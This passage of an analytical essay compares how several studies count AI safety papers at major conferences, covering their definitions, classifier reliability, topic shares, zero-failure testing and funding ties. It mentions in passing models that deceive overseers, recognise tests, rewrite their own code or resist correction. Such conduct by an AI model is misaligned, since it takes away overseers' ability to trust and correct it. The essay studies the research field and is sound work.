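Silva and Serena Oduro used a similar method on 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers come from ten conferences: the four general ones in Stanford's count, three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three on ethics and society (AIES, FAccT and EAAMO). They define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose this narrow definition because the leading AI companies use it in their safety policies.

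DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first put each paper in one of four classes, with instructions to choose ethics or safety when in doubt. This gave 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. A later version of the same model then reread these papers, using a prompt of about 4,100 words, and rated how central ethics or safety was to each. A rating of 1 meant a side note, 2 a goal equal to others, and 3 the main goal. Removing the papers rated 1 left 2,182 safety papers.

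By this count, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time.

Both narrow counts rose sharply between 2023 and 2024. In the tracker, safety papers rose from 101 to 370 and their share from 1.5% to 4.2%. In Silva's count, they rose from 160 to 580 and their share from 1.5% to 4.0%. Stanford's security and safety subtopic also grew, from 276 papers to 521, but the share of responsible AI as a whole fell slightly. The sudden rise is therefore specific to work on highly capable systems, and it barely shows up in the broad count.

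### Counting the whole literature

Leading conferences publish only a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, covers English-language AI articles in general. It defines AI safety research as work on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use.

This deliberately broad definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It normally excludes methods for protecting privacy, and public policy research is less likely to qualify. It counts only side effects that follow directly from what a system does, so an article on how widespread use of AI might destabilize governments would not qualify. The definition therefore excludes some research on catastrophes, even though it includes work on ordinary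 image classifiers.

ETO's staff labeled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, for guessing whether an article was about safety. They kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it marked as safety were about safety according to the staff. ETO used these rules to give rough labels to a training set, trained a classifier on those labels, and tested the classifier on articles it had set aside before running it on the whole collection.

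One of the clues ETO mentions is an article's year of publication. Safety articles are more common in recent years, so the year helps in guessing whether a single article is about safety, but it is a problem for measuring growth. If a rule treats newer articles as more likely to be about safety, the classifier may learn to do the same, and some of the measured growth would come from the rule. The amount depends on the rule's final weight.

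ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, estimates that safety makes up 2% of all AI research. That is far below Stanford's 8%, although both define safety broadly. ETO's figure is probably lower because it is a share of all AI research, which includes many articles that apply existing methods in medicine, engineering and other fields, and few of these would mention safety. ETO later published an update titled *Still a drop in the bucket*.

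ETO's *AI safety* has newer data, covering 2019 to 2024. Authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 articles, 21% of the world total, so the total was about 56,000. The tracker's classifier found 585 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the same six years, about one for every hundred in ETO's collection.

The growth rates differ just as much. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's yearly count of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China, while the tracker's yearly count grew 41-fold, from 9 to 370. Most of the work that ETO counts was already under way in 2019, but almost none of the work that the tracker counts was.

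ETO advises readers to treat its numbers as estimates and warns that people with a more specific idea of safety, such as a concern with the long term, may have a different body of research in mind. The warning applies to anyone interested in tail risk, because the 2% figure is better evidence of how much effort goes into making ordinary AI systems work properly than of attention to rare catastrophic failures.

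### Why the share can look flat

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. In the tracker, the share of safety papers rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but 18-fold from 2019 to 2025 and less than 9-fold from 2020 to 2025. The 25-fold figure is also sensitive to the 2019 count, which was only nine papers. If the classifier had found 18 that year, the share would have risen about 12-fold by 2026.

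The definition of a safety paper probably matters more. Suppose that 1,000 papers in one year include 80 on older subjects, such as fairness and the robustness of image classifiers, and 5 on the safety of highly capable systems. Five years later, another 1,000 papers include 30 on the older subjects and 60 on the safety of highly capable systems. The count would rise only from 85 to 90 under a definition that includes both groups, but from 5 to 60 under one that includes only the safety of highly capable systems.

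The real figures resemble this example, but the older subjects probably didn't shrink so much. If Stanford's search had caught every paper in the tracker's safety class, the rest of responsible AI would have fallen from nearly 8% of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019 to less than 2% in 2025. Ethics did not fall like that in Silva's figures, where it stayed between 5% and 7% of papers across the ten venues. The share of papers on robustness and explanation may have fallen, but the keyword search probably also missed many of the newer safety papers.

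A broader count made with a language model, which combines Silva's safety and ethics papers, rose from 5.1% of papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, about 2.4-fold. That is far less than the 13-fold rise, so the definition explains a large part of the gap. The broader count is also clearly not flat, which is another reason to doubt the keywords.

The choice of conferences seems to matter much less. Silva's safety share for 2025 is 6.4% with or without the three ethics venues. The tracker's share, from just three conferences, is 6.1%.

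*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked every paper that matched at least one keyword. This left 6,442 papers, 2,874 of which had only safety keywords.

Silva found 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled in the ten-venue collection. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these as safety. Silva's classifier put only 27% of those 1,882 in its safety class, with 32% in general machine learning, 31% in reliability and 10% in ethics. The two studies agreed much more often about ethics, where Silva's classifier gave the same label to 81% of the papers.

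Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety, which accounts for the 31% in reliability. The 32% in general machine learning are in the count because they use the vocabulary of safety, but such papers are often about improving performance. Silva mentions conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data and stays cautious about actions that the data do not cover. The narrow count leaves out nearly three-quarters of the papers in the broad one.

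### Four papers under four definitions

A definition of safety research can also depend on motive instead of subject. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a comment on the post, one of its compilers called papers by Dan Hendrycks, who is known for work on robustness, "very borderline". The compiler thought this research would have happened even if nobody had been motivated by the safety of transformative AI, but said this might be wrong.

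The table shows how four invented papers would probably be classified. The Stanford HAI column is the least certain because its results depend on the exact words in each abstract.

| Invented paper | Silva | ETO | Stanford HAI | *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier resist small malicious changes to its pictures | No, reliability | Yes | Probably | Borderline |
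| Training a model on patient records without exposing any patient | No, ethics | Usually no | Yes, as privacy | No |
| Tracing how a small language model adds two numbers | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends on the motive |
| Testing whether a large language model deceives its overseers | Yes | Yes | Only if a keyword matches | Yes |

Only the deception paper is directly about a failure that could become a catastrophe. It is also the one a keyword search could miss, because a study of deception doesn't have to use any of the standard terms for responsible AI.

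Silva counts the arithmetic paper as safety research because of a rule on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Under this rule, work that gives general insight into how models reason counts as safety even when the model is a toy. There is a reasonable argument for the rule, since people may one day need to read a model's reasoning to detect deception. But someone who is just curious about neural networks could write the same paper. So even a narrow definition of safety covers a good deal more than work on rare disasters.

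Papers on image classifiers are the hardest to classify. Silva counts robustness work as reliability research for narrow vision models and as safety research for language models and agents. Two papers with nearly the same mathematics could therefore be classified differently because one covers attacks on images and the other attacks on prompts. Some researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models may have entered the safety count without changing what they worried about.

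The motive test comes closest to measuring concern, but it is the hardest to apply. Authors seldom explain in an abstract why they chose a subject, so readers mostly have to guess whether they would have chosen it without worries about safety. Nobody has applied the test to all the papers at a major conference.

### How reliable the labels are

Silva had a second language model, Gemma 4, repeat both stages of the sorting on samples of the papers. Raw agreement between two labelers can mislead when one answer is very common. Two people who mark every email as genuine agree perfectly without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

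kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the labelers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek and Gemma agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was about ethics or safety at all, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was a real goal of the paper or a side note, but kappa was only 0.46.

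At that stage, DeepSeek passed about 77% of the papers. The published statistics imply that Gemma passed about 91%. If both had passed papers at random at these rates, they would have agreed on:

- chance agreement: 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 = 0.72
- kappa: (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

So the models agreed 13 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 28. Kappa can be unfairly low when most papers pass, and Silva also reports 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less sensitive to this. The pass rates are more informative than either number. If Gemma passed 91% of papers and DeepSeek 77%, nearly all their disagreements were over papers that Gemma would have kept and DeepSeek would have removed.

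One of the two authors read 34 of these disputed papers and agreed with DeepSeek on 29. The author used the same definitions as the prompts, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek applied them as intended. Someone with a looser definition of a goal might have agreed with Gemma. The evidence on safety is also limited, because the sample for this stage included only 100 randomly chosen safety papers. Most of the rest were about race, the main subject of the study.

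This weakest label has a large effect on the growth figure. Silva says that before the check on motive, the share of safety papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, and concludes that the trend does not depend on the check. That is true of the rise in percentage points, but a gap of 1.5 points would put the unchecked share at about 2% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, a fourfold rise. The 13-fold figure depends on the check removing roughly three-quarters of the candidate papers from 2020 and only about a fifth of those from 2025.

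That difference may be justified, because a 2020 paper that mentions safety in passing is probably less focused on the subject than a typical one from 2025. But if Gemma's decisions had been used, the growth would presumably have been closer to fourfold than 13-fold.

The opposite error, counting ordinary papers as safety papers, matters just as much. If the classifier mislabels 1 in every 500 ordinary papers this way, it adds about 14 papers to the 2020 count and 38 to the 2025 count. The true 2020 count would then be 20 instead of 34, while the 2025 count would hardly change. The true rise would be about 21-fold instead of 13-fold, and no ordinary check would detect an error rate this low.

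Silva's figures show a rise of about 6 percentage points from 2020 to 2025, and the corrections above barely change it. This rise is a much more reliable measure than multiples such as 13-fold and 25-fold, which are large mainly because the classifiers found so few papers at the start.

There is less evidence that the tracker is reliable. The team published the classifier's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can look for mistakes, but its post includes no agreement figures. The team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and neighboring classes is fuzzy. It also adjusted the prompt several times until the results fit its criteria, which is a sensible way to build a classifier but can also make it fit the team's expectations.

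The tracker and Silva's count give similar figures, with 1.5% each for 2023 and 6.1% and 6.4% respectively for 2025, but they are far from independent confirmation of each other. Both rely on DeepSeek models, which probably share much of their training and could easily make the same mistakes. Both also use only titles and abstracts, and more than half of Silva's papers come from the three conferences in the tracker.

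The categories are nearly the same too. Silva's name for the safety class, "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment", is almost identical to the tracker's, and Silva's 19 safety topics include all 17 of the tracker's. If a definition is wrong, two similar models applying it to many of the same papers will repeat the error, and their labels will agree.

The tracker and Silva differ on the early papers, which are few. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the tracker from 2020 to 2022, whereas more than half of Silva's safety papers from 2020 were on interpretability. The tracker found only 26 safety papers for 2020 and Silva found 34, so a few different decisions could explain the difference, but the growth figures also use these papers as their base.

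Gemma provides the strongest confirmation because it comes from a different family of models, but it supports the choice of class better than the judgment of motive. It also used the same prompts. A more demanding test would have two groups of people with different views of AI safety label a few hundred papers each, without seeing any model's answers.

### The years before 2019

None of these counts gives safety's share of papers at the main conferences for 2016, 2017 or 2018, when the first workshops on reliable machine learning took place. Stanford's series and the tracker begin in 2019, and Silva's begins in 2020. ETO's estimate goes back to 2017 but is a single figure for all AI literature. The count by Ma and colleagues also starts in 2017, but its category closest to safety combines interpretability and fairness with applications of machine learning.

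Other sources cover those years without giving a share. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI Safety: State of the Field Through Quantitative Lens*, found from bibliographic records that research activity had increased significantly since 2015. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* charts written research on the safety of transformative AI since 2016. The database includes many kinds of work, such as manuscripts and white papers that never appeared at a conference, so it can show that a small community was writing more but not whether the rest of the field was paying attention.

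Even a perfect count of the main-track papers from those years would be hard to use. If safety's share had been the same as the tracker's 0.3% for 2019, NeurIPS and ICLR together would have accepted two such papers in 2016, three in 2017 and four or five in 2018. With so few papers in 2016, one more acceptance that year could cut the measured growth since then by a third. The Barcelona workshop of December 2016, by contrast, had 29 papers on AI safety by its sponsor's generous count.

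## What the counted papers study

A classifier that finds safety papers can also sort them by topic. The topics are a better guide than the totals to how much of the work concerns rare catastrophes, because a paper on how a small model adds two numbers and a paper on a model that deceives its overseers each count as one safety paper in the totals.

### The main topics

In Silva's second pass, the language model gave each of the 2,182 safety papers one main topic from a list of 19. The tracker sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 of those topics.

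| Main topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | Share | Tracker, 2019–2026 (partial) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 657 | 28.2% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | 286 | 12.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | 298 | 12.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 164 | 7.0% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluation | 91 | 4.2% | no such topic | |
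| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% | 27 | 1.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% | 34 | 1.5% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 11 | 0.5% | 55 | 2.4% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.4% |
| Biological risk | 1 | 0.05% | 3 | 0.1% |
| All others | 81 | 3.7% | 139 | 6.0% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers and 60% of the tracker's. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to learn what harm someone could get it to cause. Alignment training adjusts a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The smaller topics include safeguards, which are defenses such as filters that block dangerous requests; scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check; and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave.

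The four tail topics are the ones most closely related to catastrophe. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Silva counts 28 papers in the four topics, which is 1.3% of the safety papers and about one in 2,500 of all the papers that ten conferences accepted over six years. Only one paper is on biological risk, the same number as on the welfare of AI systems. Silva and Oduro found these low counts surprising because fear of catastrophe is central to the public case for AI safety.

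The count depends on which topics are included. Silva's count rises to 62 with three related topics that could reasonably be included: monitoring, auditing by outsiders, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. Adding scalable oversight and agent foundations, which mostly concern systems more capable than today's, brings it to 212, or 9.7% of the safety papers. The tracker has no auditing topic, but the other additions bring its count to 350, or 15.0%. Even with this broad definition, at least 85% of the safety papers in both counts have some other main topic.

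### Why one count has 28 papers and the other 101

The tracker has 101 papers in the four tail topics, which is 4.3% of its safety papers and about one in 550 of all the papers it covers. That is 3.6 times Silva's number, even though the tracker covers three conferences and Silva covers ten.

Part of the gap comes from the years covered. Silva stops at 2025, while 999 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers are from 2026, even without that year's NeurIPS. Scheming and dangerous-capability evaluation went from almost no papers to a few dozen in recent years, so 2026 probably has more than its share of them. If the 101 papers were spread evenly over the tracker's safety papers, about 58 would date from before 2026, twice Silva's number. For the tracker to have had only 28 by the end of 2025, the tail topics would need to have risen from 2.1% of its safety papers before 2026 to 7.3% in 2026, a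 steep but possible increase.

The tracker's team also scored how central safety was to each paper but, unlike Silva, kept papers in which it was only a side note. This difference probably explains little of the gap. Papers on scheming models rarely treat safety as a side note, so Silva's rule probably removed few tail papers.

The lists of topics may matter more. The tracker has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluation and Silva's count has 11, a difference that accounts for 44 of the 73 extra papers. Silva's list has two topics that the tracker's lacks, and one of them, harm and trustworthiness evaluation, has 91 papers. Without that topic, the tracker may have classified general tests of harmful answers as dangerous-capability evaluation. If that happened often, some of its 55 papers are about ordinary harmful output and have little to do with weapons or hacking.

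Both counts probably miss some relevant work. They assign each paper only one main topic, so a paper that attacks a model to extract instructions for growing a pathogen may be counted under red-teaming. Silva's count also omits tests of dangerous capabilities in the datasets track. The tracker's count presumably does too, because its 2025 total for the same three conferences is within 1% of Silva's.

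The published checks on Silva's labels do not settle the matter either. The second model, Gemma, agreed with DeepSeek on a paper's topic group 85% of the time. But all four tail topics are in the same group as safeguards and general harm evaluation, so the check cannot show whether the models agreed about which papers were on scheming. Small labeling errors could also change the count substantially. If 1% of the papers in the three largest topics really belonged in the tail topics, the count would rise from 28 to 44.

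Either number is small enough that a few people could read every paper in a couple of weeks, which would settle the difference better than a third classifier would.

### Sorting by harm instead of method

Most topics in these two lists are methods, such as interpretability or red-teaming. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) instead sorted papers by the kind of harm they address. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers on generative AI at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2025. In 2025, more than 2,000 papers matched their safety keywords, about 12% of all papers at those conferences.

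The two largest areas were discrimination and hate speech, and what Chalkidis and Søgaard call information hazards, which are mostly false or misleading answers. Malicious use came third, with far fewer papers. It covers cyberattacks, child abuse material, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so only part of it concerns catastrophes. Loss of control is not one of their areas, although it appears in the taxonomy of AI risks they started from.

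The method doesn't use DeepSeek or Silva's definitions, so this is useful evidence that tail topics are scarce, although keyword searches miss papers too. Chalkidis and Søgaard also had a different complaint, that there was too little work on lost skills and addiction to chatbots. They found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025.

They suggest five reasons for the pattern, and stress that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Two of the five could also explain why there are so few papers on rare catastrophes. One is that researchers prefer harms they can easily identify, such as hateful sentences, which are also fairly easy to collect into a data set. The other is that researchers under pressure to publish choose problems where they expect progress. Researchers studying a catastrophe that has never happened have no examples to collect and no score to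 improve.

### From pictures to prompts

The mix of topics has changed, but the two counts seem to show different trends. In the tracker, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest topic in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Over the same years, topic groups that involve attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations fell from 18% to under 1%.

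The early shares rest on very few papers, and Silva's 56% is based on only 19. The shares also depend on how robustness papers are classified. Before chatbots became popular, most robustness papers were about images, and Silva's rules put those under reliability. The tracker has a similar reliability class, but it counts 298 robustness papers to Silva's 127, which suggests that its classifier let more of them into the safety class.

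The disagreement mostly disappears if red-teaming and adversarial robustness are counted together, since both are about attacks. Together they have 584 papers in the tracker, close to interpretability's 657. Research on attack and defense remained a large part of the field, but its focus shifted from images to prompts.

The older work on pictures drew sharp criticism at the time. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked at papers that proposed defenses against adversarial examples and justified them on security grounds. In well over fifty of these papers, the attacker receives a random image from the data set, may change it only slightly, up to a fixed mathematical distance, and wins if the model mislabels the result.

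Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need to make changes that no person could notice, and found no compelling example. The most common scenario in the papers was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. But someone who wants a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car must be able to cope with a missing one.

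Real attackers behave differently. Spammers build an image from scratch to get past a filter. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop or refilm the video to avoid detection, and their viewers don't mind the changes.

The scores were also weaker than they looked. Papers usually reported how often a model failed when an attacker altered images from the test set. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is an average over the data, "not a worst case guarantee". Other researchers had already shown that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than the original papers claimed. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the critique with Gilmer and others, made a similar appeal at SafeML the next year.

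The criticism applies only to papers that claimed a security benefit, and Gilmer and colleagues accepted that small changes to images may be worth studying for other reasons. It also dates from 2018, before most of the papers in either count. Papers on language models usually study more realistic attackers, because anyone can type any prompt into a public chatbot. But a study of tail risk needs a very harmful outcome as well as a realistic attacker, and many jailbreak papers count a rude or mildly illegal answer as a success.

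### What a clean test can show

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy under attack from 50% to 60% on 10,000 test images. The model still fails on 4,000 of them, so the result is about failures that are common under attack. It gives no information about a failure that happens once in a million uses.

A perfect score would leave a lot open as well. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

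- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system has no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If people then use the system 10 million times a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

The true number could also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. A tester would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day, and about 110 billion to bring it down to one in ten years. Nobody would bother with 110 billion tests if each failure were a wrong film recommendation, but that many are needed if one failure could be a catastrophe, and no conference paper comes close to running them.

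*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method of bounding a failure rate from a test with no failures to statistical work of 1934, and cites a 1993 paper to show that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes a very large number of trials. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), mechanical and electrical engineers typically use zero-failure tests to certify that a product is reliable. The simple version of the bound assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. Chatbots break this assumption because an ordinary request for a recipe and a determined attempt to get weapon instructions have very different chances of going wrong. The bound therefore holds only for uses that resemble the test.

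*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes multilevel splitting, an old method for estimating the probability of a rare failure without waiting for one. It breaks the failure into steps and multiplies together the probabilities of each step given the previous one. If a disaster needs three steps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, the disaster has a 1 in a million chance. A tester can measure each step with a few thousand trials. This works only if the tester knows the steps and can start tests from the middle of the chain.

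Another method extrapolates from the worst results in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the most dangerous queries to forecast the risk at a larger scale. The paper regards testing on billions of queries before release as intractable, so some extrapolation is unavoidable. The forecast depends on future queries resembling the test queries, and queries from a new kind of misuse would not.

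Most safety papers do neither. In Silva's count, 93.8% of them rely on automated metrics, 37.6% analyze the inside of a model, and 21.4% design attacks, with some papers counted in more than one group. A forecast of rare failures would also use automated metrics, but the typical metric in these papers is a score on a fixed set of questions.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, 33 searched for new examples of known risks, and 2 could reveal unforeseen risks. For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of answers that passed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

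A pass rate that ignores severity has the same flaw as accuracy in the example of systems A and B. It also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. These rates look similar, but the model answered more than twice the share of hateful requests, and such requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real chats, so the estimated exposure was about six times higher. This correction still leaves out how much harm each failure does. It is also hard to apply to catastrophic misuse, because a rare request may not appear in the collection at all.

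### Evidence from systems in use

A product used 10 million times a day produces a thousand times as many trials in one day as a test with 10,000 items. Real use is therefore the most likely place to observe a very rare failure, but only 0.8% of Silva's safety papers, about 17, draw on deployed systems, and 0.4% audit one. The shares for ethics papers are 4.8% and 4.9%.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at the same gap in a different set of papers, covering work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439, or 12%. That total may count the safety and reliability papers twice, because the published figures for all generative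 AI papers add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 fewer. If so, the share is 14%.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas where deployed systems could do damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation, false answers and copyright. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 217 academic papers (6% of the academic total) and 67 corporate ones (4% of the corporate total). Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use to keep harmful content out of their products.

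These figures are rough. The words listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that mentions only patients. It could also count a paper that only tests a model on finance exam questions, without any data from real use. When Strauss and colleagues used two language models to assess the papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15% to 35% were rated as dealing substantively with issues after release.

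Most of the eight areas involve frequent harms of moderate size, so the lack of papers on them does not by itself show a lack of attention to tail risk. But research on both kinds of harm needs records of what users asked, how the models answered and which incidents followed. Companies hold these records and have legal and commercial reasons to keep them private. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted researchers structured access to them, with legal protection for both sides. A researcher measuring a one-in-a-million failure would need that kind of access more than a better benchmark.

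Strauss and colleagues also argue that commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk have both drawn companies away from studying deployed products. In their account, alignment research and evaluation grew out of concern with unlikely but catastrophic events. This seems to contradict Silva, who found almost no papers on such events. They can both be right if the concern shaped which methods became popular, while the papers that use those methods mostly study everyday behavior. For example, an alignment paper may use a method that became popular because of worries about human extinction, but measure only whether users prefer the new model's answers.

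### The case for counting ordinary reliability

Some researchers would count reliability work as part of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering that other industries have practiced for decades. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers treat making parts reliable as central to preventing disasters.

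The argument is based on a systematic review. On November 1, 2023, the reviewers searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383. To be included, a paper had to be mainly about AI, state a clear need for safe AI, and offer lessons beyond one narrow application.

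Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by bad labels or unusual data. Lack of monitoring, which includes work on interpretability, was second, and systems built to the wrong requirements were third. The least common was undesirable behavior, which includes agents that rewrite their own code, agents that resist correction, and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. The most common method was developing and testing algorithms. About 10% of the papers offered mathematical proofs, often with no experiments.

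"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that equating AI safety with existential risk may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe. The paper still treats existential risk as an important subject. It also argues that the division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple, since ideas such as robustness and accepting correction matter for both.

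The review is good evidence that people who call their work safety research mostly study ordinary failures. It is weaker evidence of how much research there is of each type. The search word "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on noise and outliers. The review also stops in late 2023, just before the steep rise in work on language models, and mostly leaves out research that never went through peer review.

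The comparison with aviation is only partly convincing. Aircraft engines fail in known ways, and engineers can use records of past failures to estimate the chance of another. Better parts reduce both minor faults and disasters of these kinds. The same could be true for AI, for example if a system that controls a power grid misreads a sensor. It would not be true for a model that behaves well in tests because it has learned to recognize them. Making that model more accurate on noisy data would not change its aims, and could make it better at pursuing them. How much ordinary reliability work reduces the risk of rare catastrophes therefore depends on how much of that risk comes from accidents and how much from systems with the wrong goals. People who disagree about the definition of safety often disagree about that too.

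A paper on a general method such as interpretability may help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one, just as a paper on metal fatigue may help prevent a plane crash. Only 2% of the interpretability papers Silva counted mention harm to people in their abstracts, but this is little evidence either way, because Silva's coding rule excluded general references to catastrophic risk.

Interpretability could also help find failures too rare to show up in testing. The rule of three limits what someone can learn by only watching a system and waiting for it to fail. A researcher who could read a model's internal workings might find a mechanism that would cause harm on one input in a hundred million, without ever seeing that input. This would require reading large models reliably enough to trust the result, and a paper on a toy model falls far short of showing that researchers can do so.

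The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how much the general papers contribute. If one in ten of Silva's 761 interpretability papers eventually helps to find such a mechanism, that is 76 papers, nearly three times as many as in all the tail topics together. If one in a hundred does, that is about 8. Readers cannot tell from a title and abstract which figure is closer, and in many cases the authors would not know either.

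## Who writes, funds and cites safety papers

The number of safety papers could rise because a small, dedicated community is growing or because researchers elsewhere in machine learning have taken up the subject. People who call safety research mainstream usually mean that it has spread to the wider field. Author affiliations, acknowledgments and citations give some evidence of whether it has.

### The dedicated community

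Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community by observing its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In Silva's summary, they describe researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance who share a focus on long-term and catastrophic risk, use the same methods and have overlapping funders. The community has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also noted close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that members would come to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem and so left behind the drawbacks of universities, and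 perhaps some of their strengths.

If this community wrote nearly all safety papers, their number would mostly reflect how many people it had recruited and how much its funders were spending. The tracker's team tried to estimate something close to the community's share of conference papers, which an ethnography can't show.

### Papers with a safety organization behind them

The team listed safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders, then searched for their names in the front matter and acknowledgments of the papers in the tracker's safety class. A language model classified every match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. It also picked the organization that had probably led the work on each paper.

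About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had a confirmed link, or 26%. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had one, but nine papers are too few for that share to mean much. The team's figures imply that about 450 of the 1,329 papers from 2019 to 2025 had one, or a third. In 2026, before NeurIPS, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. That is about half the earlier share, though the team describes the share as slightly shrinking.

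The number of safety papers without a link to the organizations that started the field rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, accounting for about 85% of the growth in safety papers over that period. This suggests that most people now writing safety papers work outside those organizations.

The team calls its figures a lower bound. The search misses safety organizations that aren't on its list, and it covers only the affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments, so it also misses a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The share could have stayed at a third only if the search missed more than half of the links in 2026 but few in earlier years. The list may lack many newer organizations, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

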